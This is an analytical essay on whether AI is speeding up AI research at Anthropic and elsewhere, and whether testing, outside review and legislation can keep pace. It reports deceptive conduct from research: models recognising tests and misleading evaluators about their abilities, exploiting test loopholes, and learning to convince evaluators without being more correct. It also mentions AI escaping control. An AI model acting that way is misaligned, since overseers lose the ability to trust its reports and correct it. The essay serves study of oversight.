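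The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the ECI became about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by trial and error to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later, so it may have been late to benefit from the same method. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration it found on three of four capability measures to reasoning models.

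Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because AI agents were still too weak. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, to human research. These facts don't refute METR's guess of 80%, which is about the acceleration still under way in October, when AI was doing more of the research. But a steady doubled pace is consistent with either explanation, and METR's reasons for choosing between them are redacted.

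### How much more are researchers getting done?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied the useful work of human researchers by much more than two. This larger factor is the labour uplift. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it may be about ten. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

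Cotra reasons that because training compute still grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must more than double for the overall pace to double. She estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that computing power for experiments matters about as much as labour and that σ is 1. Under these assumptions, research output grows with the square root of labour when computing power doesn't speed up. The required uplift is therefore the square of the acceleration in algorithms, or between fourfold and ninefold.

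Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find, so after several months, maintaining the doubled pace takes a larger uplift than reaching it did. She therefore raises her estimate of the required uplift to about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. A tenfold uplift is like each researcher doing ten days' work in one day, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

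Small changes in this calculation's inputs have large effects on its result. Suppose chips and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If the pace of progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving three times as fast, and squaring this gives a ninefold uplift. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, as METR estimated from all developers' models, the same steps give a 3.2-fold uplift. Cotra's figure also can't serve as evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because her calculation assumes it did.

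METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the uplift from AI using the amount of code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, a standard economic model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that this result, an uplift of close to three, barely changes with σ, which here describes how well extra code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast to yield eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they would have spent more time coding, and a roughly fourfold speed-up would be enough.

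The amount of code may overstate how much useful work is done, however. AI can take more lines to do the same job, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. Adjusting for wordier code alone could bring the uplift down to about 2. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Part of the gap between 2.5 and ten may be real. Kwa's figure is for the spring and excludes help with other work, while Cotra's is for the autumn and covers everything researchers do. She points out that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Such reports are unreliable, though. In a METR trial with early-2025 AI, experienced programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

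### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Anthropic's experience may not be typical. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

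Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The article uses this term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be valuable without making the whole process much faster, so the October finding deserves more weight as a measure of speed.

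A speed-up also doesn't have to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated what self-sustaining acceleration would take. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which puts r at about 1, so each tripling of efficiency needs about three times as much cumulative effort as the last. Each tripling also adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. To keep up the pace, a seven-point gain must therefore make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

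When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. That gives an observed gain of about 9% per point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their uplift.

Both percentages are too uncertain to settle the question. A tenfold uplift over the same 16 points would put the figure at about 15%. But labour is only part of research effort, and if it counts for half, as Cotra assumes, the figure would fall to about 7%. The threshold could also be lower, at about 8%, using Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for r in language models. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the return per point has been rising, which an average over 16 points would not show.

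They add that an acceleration might be confined to narrow capabilities, the skills AI needs to improve algorithms, rather than extend to the broad capabilities that raise output across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other tasks with easily checked answers, but slowly at work that requires judgement or hard-to-collect data. METR's estimate fits this possibility, since it covers only well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far it applies to real-world work.

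Even the narrow loop could stall if AI can improve only some of the algorithms involved in training. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing power, making one of them 100 times as efficient without improving the other reduces the total needed by slightly less than half. Progress would speed up briefly and then slow down. But an AI that was good only at optimisation might discover a much better way for AI to learn, and its narrow progress would then become broad.

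### What the speed-up reveals about bottlenecks

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what METR's findings imply for each stage of the software loop. His view changed most on the first stage, in which a higher ECI score gives a company more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced far more useful labour than he expected.

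The second stage turns labour into total research effort, and a compute bottleneck would appear here. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless the supply of computing power also accelerates. He finds it more plausible that computing power caps progress at several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test this, so he considers the second stage only slightly stronger than before. The speed-up also doesn't show how well algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing.

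In the third stage, research effort produces a higher score. Davidson thinks progress may have become somewhat easier, because METR believes that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. People who doubt that AI provided the extra labour still have to explain the speed-up, either because the same effort now yields more progress or because Anthropic greatly increased some other input, such as staff or computing power for experiments.

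Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, but he says the evidence "could still go either way".

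## Could AI progress outpace oversight?

Even a feedback loop that never becomes explosive could cause trouble if AI improves faster than people can check it. Oversight includes testing models, doing safety research, reviewing decisions inside companies and passing laws. These take time, and AI doesn't speed them all up equally.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific view. Governments set it up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It summarises evidence for policymakers but doesn't recommend specific policies. The report is not entirely separate from the research on takeoff, because Davidson, Hadshar and Ho, who all study the software loop, were in the writing group for the 2026 edition.

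The first International Report on AI Safety appeared in January 2025. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, a notice from Bengio's research institute, Mila, lists the speed of future progress as a question in urgent need of research and loss of control as a risk.

By October 2025, Bengio thought AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and the team released a Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The update contains little about AI speeding up AI research. It mentions AI that optimises algorithms, such as AlphaEvolve, but describes AI systems as research assistants that could not yet replace scientists. It has more on oversight, including a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave answers that misled evaluators about their abilities.

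The February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a possibility on which experts disagree. If each advance that speeds up AI research also helps produce the next, "decades of progress could happen in years". In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting events of many kinds, gave 8%.

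Bengio and colleagues find that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Some experts consider it implausible that AI could escape human control altogether, while others think such an escape could end in human extinction.

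The 2026 edition judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for such an escape, but its evidence stops in December 2025, before most of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic.

### Fewer chances to correct mistakes

Suppose it takes three months to study a new model, find a flaw and test a correction. Researchers can do this four times if a new generation arrives once a year, but only once if one arrives every three months. If the flawed model also writes code and prepares training data for its successor, a mistake that nobody has caught may carry over to the new model.

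Some mistakes take much longer than three months to find. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that guard against misuse in chemistry and biology. At twice the old pace, AI would make almost two years' worth of progress in eleven months.

Outside review is slow too. On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's account of the risks from its models as of 15 July. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in the 16 weeks between those dates as it used to make in more than seven months. Legislation is even slower. If a law takes three years to pass and put into effect, a doubled pace means legislators have to anticipate what used to be six years of progress.

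Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Faster progress makes this dilemma harder because researchers have less time to study each level of AI capability before the next one arrives.

Eth and Davidson point out that software-driven progress also weakens rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This amount is easier to measure than what a model can do. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and models trained at that level have a dangerous ability. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, developers can produce the same ability with 10²⁵ operations, and the rule no longer applies. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below such a limit.

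Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would need current estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment. Limits on training also don't cover improvements from giving a model more computing power when it answers a question.

### Anthropic's threshold

Companies can see their own research speeding up well before a government can, so they could warn others sooner. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for this purpose. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

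The other is to make two years' worth of progress in one year because of AI. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because progress speeds up by less than productivity does. The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling, so it can apply before the doubling happens.

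In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top scores on its best tests.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

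In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February report.

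The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The public wording mattered because "not yet" suggested that Anthropic was not close to the threshold, when it privately thought it might have passed it.

Anthropic's public position then changed within about two weeks, through three versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing:

- On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
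- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The day before the last announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner notes that this statement and the announcement can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading. Cotra had argued on 6 November that METR's findings already put Anthropic over the threshold.

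A warning can reasonably rely on expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

Zinner describes several Anthropic plans that apply once the threshold is met. The company intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with human intentions. Its own testers should become better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Risk reports should describe the company's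 progress, and outsiders should review them.

None of these plans is a pause. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company is still working out what meeting the threshold implies. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic has no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision, and that it is considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

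### How much time might be left?

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

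METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026. When they kept only the simulation runs that matched this speedup, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

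The best reason to doubt the forecast is that it depends heavily on one uncertain number. At the low end of METR's range, with the same guess about AI's share, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.24, rather than 1.7.

Keeping only the runs that match the present is also risky, because a model that gave the present a very low probability may have the wrong structure, and its few matching runs may be poor guides to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods offer limited reassurance, since several also rely on Anthropic's data or on its staff's reports of their own productivity.

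If the forecast is right, the superhuman researcher will arrive about two to 14 months after the forecast was published, which is less time than most major legislation takes.

### Can oversight catch up?

AI can also do safety research. If it speeds up that research as much as it speeds up work on more capable models, researchers might still have time to make as many corrections in each generation of models. They are already developing what Bengio and colleagues call scalable oversight, in which some AI systems supervise others. Anthropic's plan to record its development work also needs AI to read the records, because there would be too many for people to read.

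But safety work may be harder to speed up. Suppose half of a safety study consists of coding and experiments, which AI makes ten times as fast, and the other half consists of human judgement and waiting for evidence from real use. The study would then take 55% as long as before, so it would fall slightly behind if AI progress doubled in speed. METR's estimate of the speed-up is for well-specified tasks, and the task of deciding whether a model is trustworthy is seldom well specified.

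Flawed AI could also do safety research that looks better than it is. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. AI labour is therefore most useful where people can easily check the result, such as when an AI system finds and demonstrates a way around a safeguard. It is less useful for judging whether a more capable model is hiding something.

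Developers could instead slow down, which would give every kind of oversight more time. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do this. It is difficult for one company to slow down alone, because it may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a model for more testing. Governments face a similar problem when they compete with other countries.

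Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to complete the loop in which AI improves AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't. His conclusion may overstate how much a modest slowdown would hurt Anthropic's competitive position. If Anthropic has doubled its pace while Google has seen no significant acceleration, Anthropic could give up part of its gain and still improve faster than Google. A longer pause would need cooperation, and Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

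Companies and governments would also have to agree on when to slow down. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching how well AI does real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve, and whether qualitatively new abilities appear. Outsiders can test released models for task performance and new abilities, but companies may be using more capable models that they haven't released. Companies also have the best data on their own algorithms.

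Outside assessors can help with this, and they have begun to work inside AI companies. METR had access to Anthropic's private risk report, so it could tell the public that the August wording understated the acceleration. The terms of their access are also improving. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can still require narrow redactions.

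Even with access, though, assessors can fall behind AI development. METR assessed Anthropic's research from records and interviews, without trying the unreleased models itself. It published its doubts about the July models only after Anthropic had spent nearly four more months developing their successors. Assessors could shorten this delay by reporting continuously, but Anthropic would still decide whether to slow down in response.
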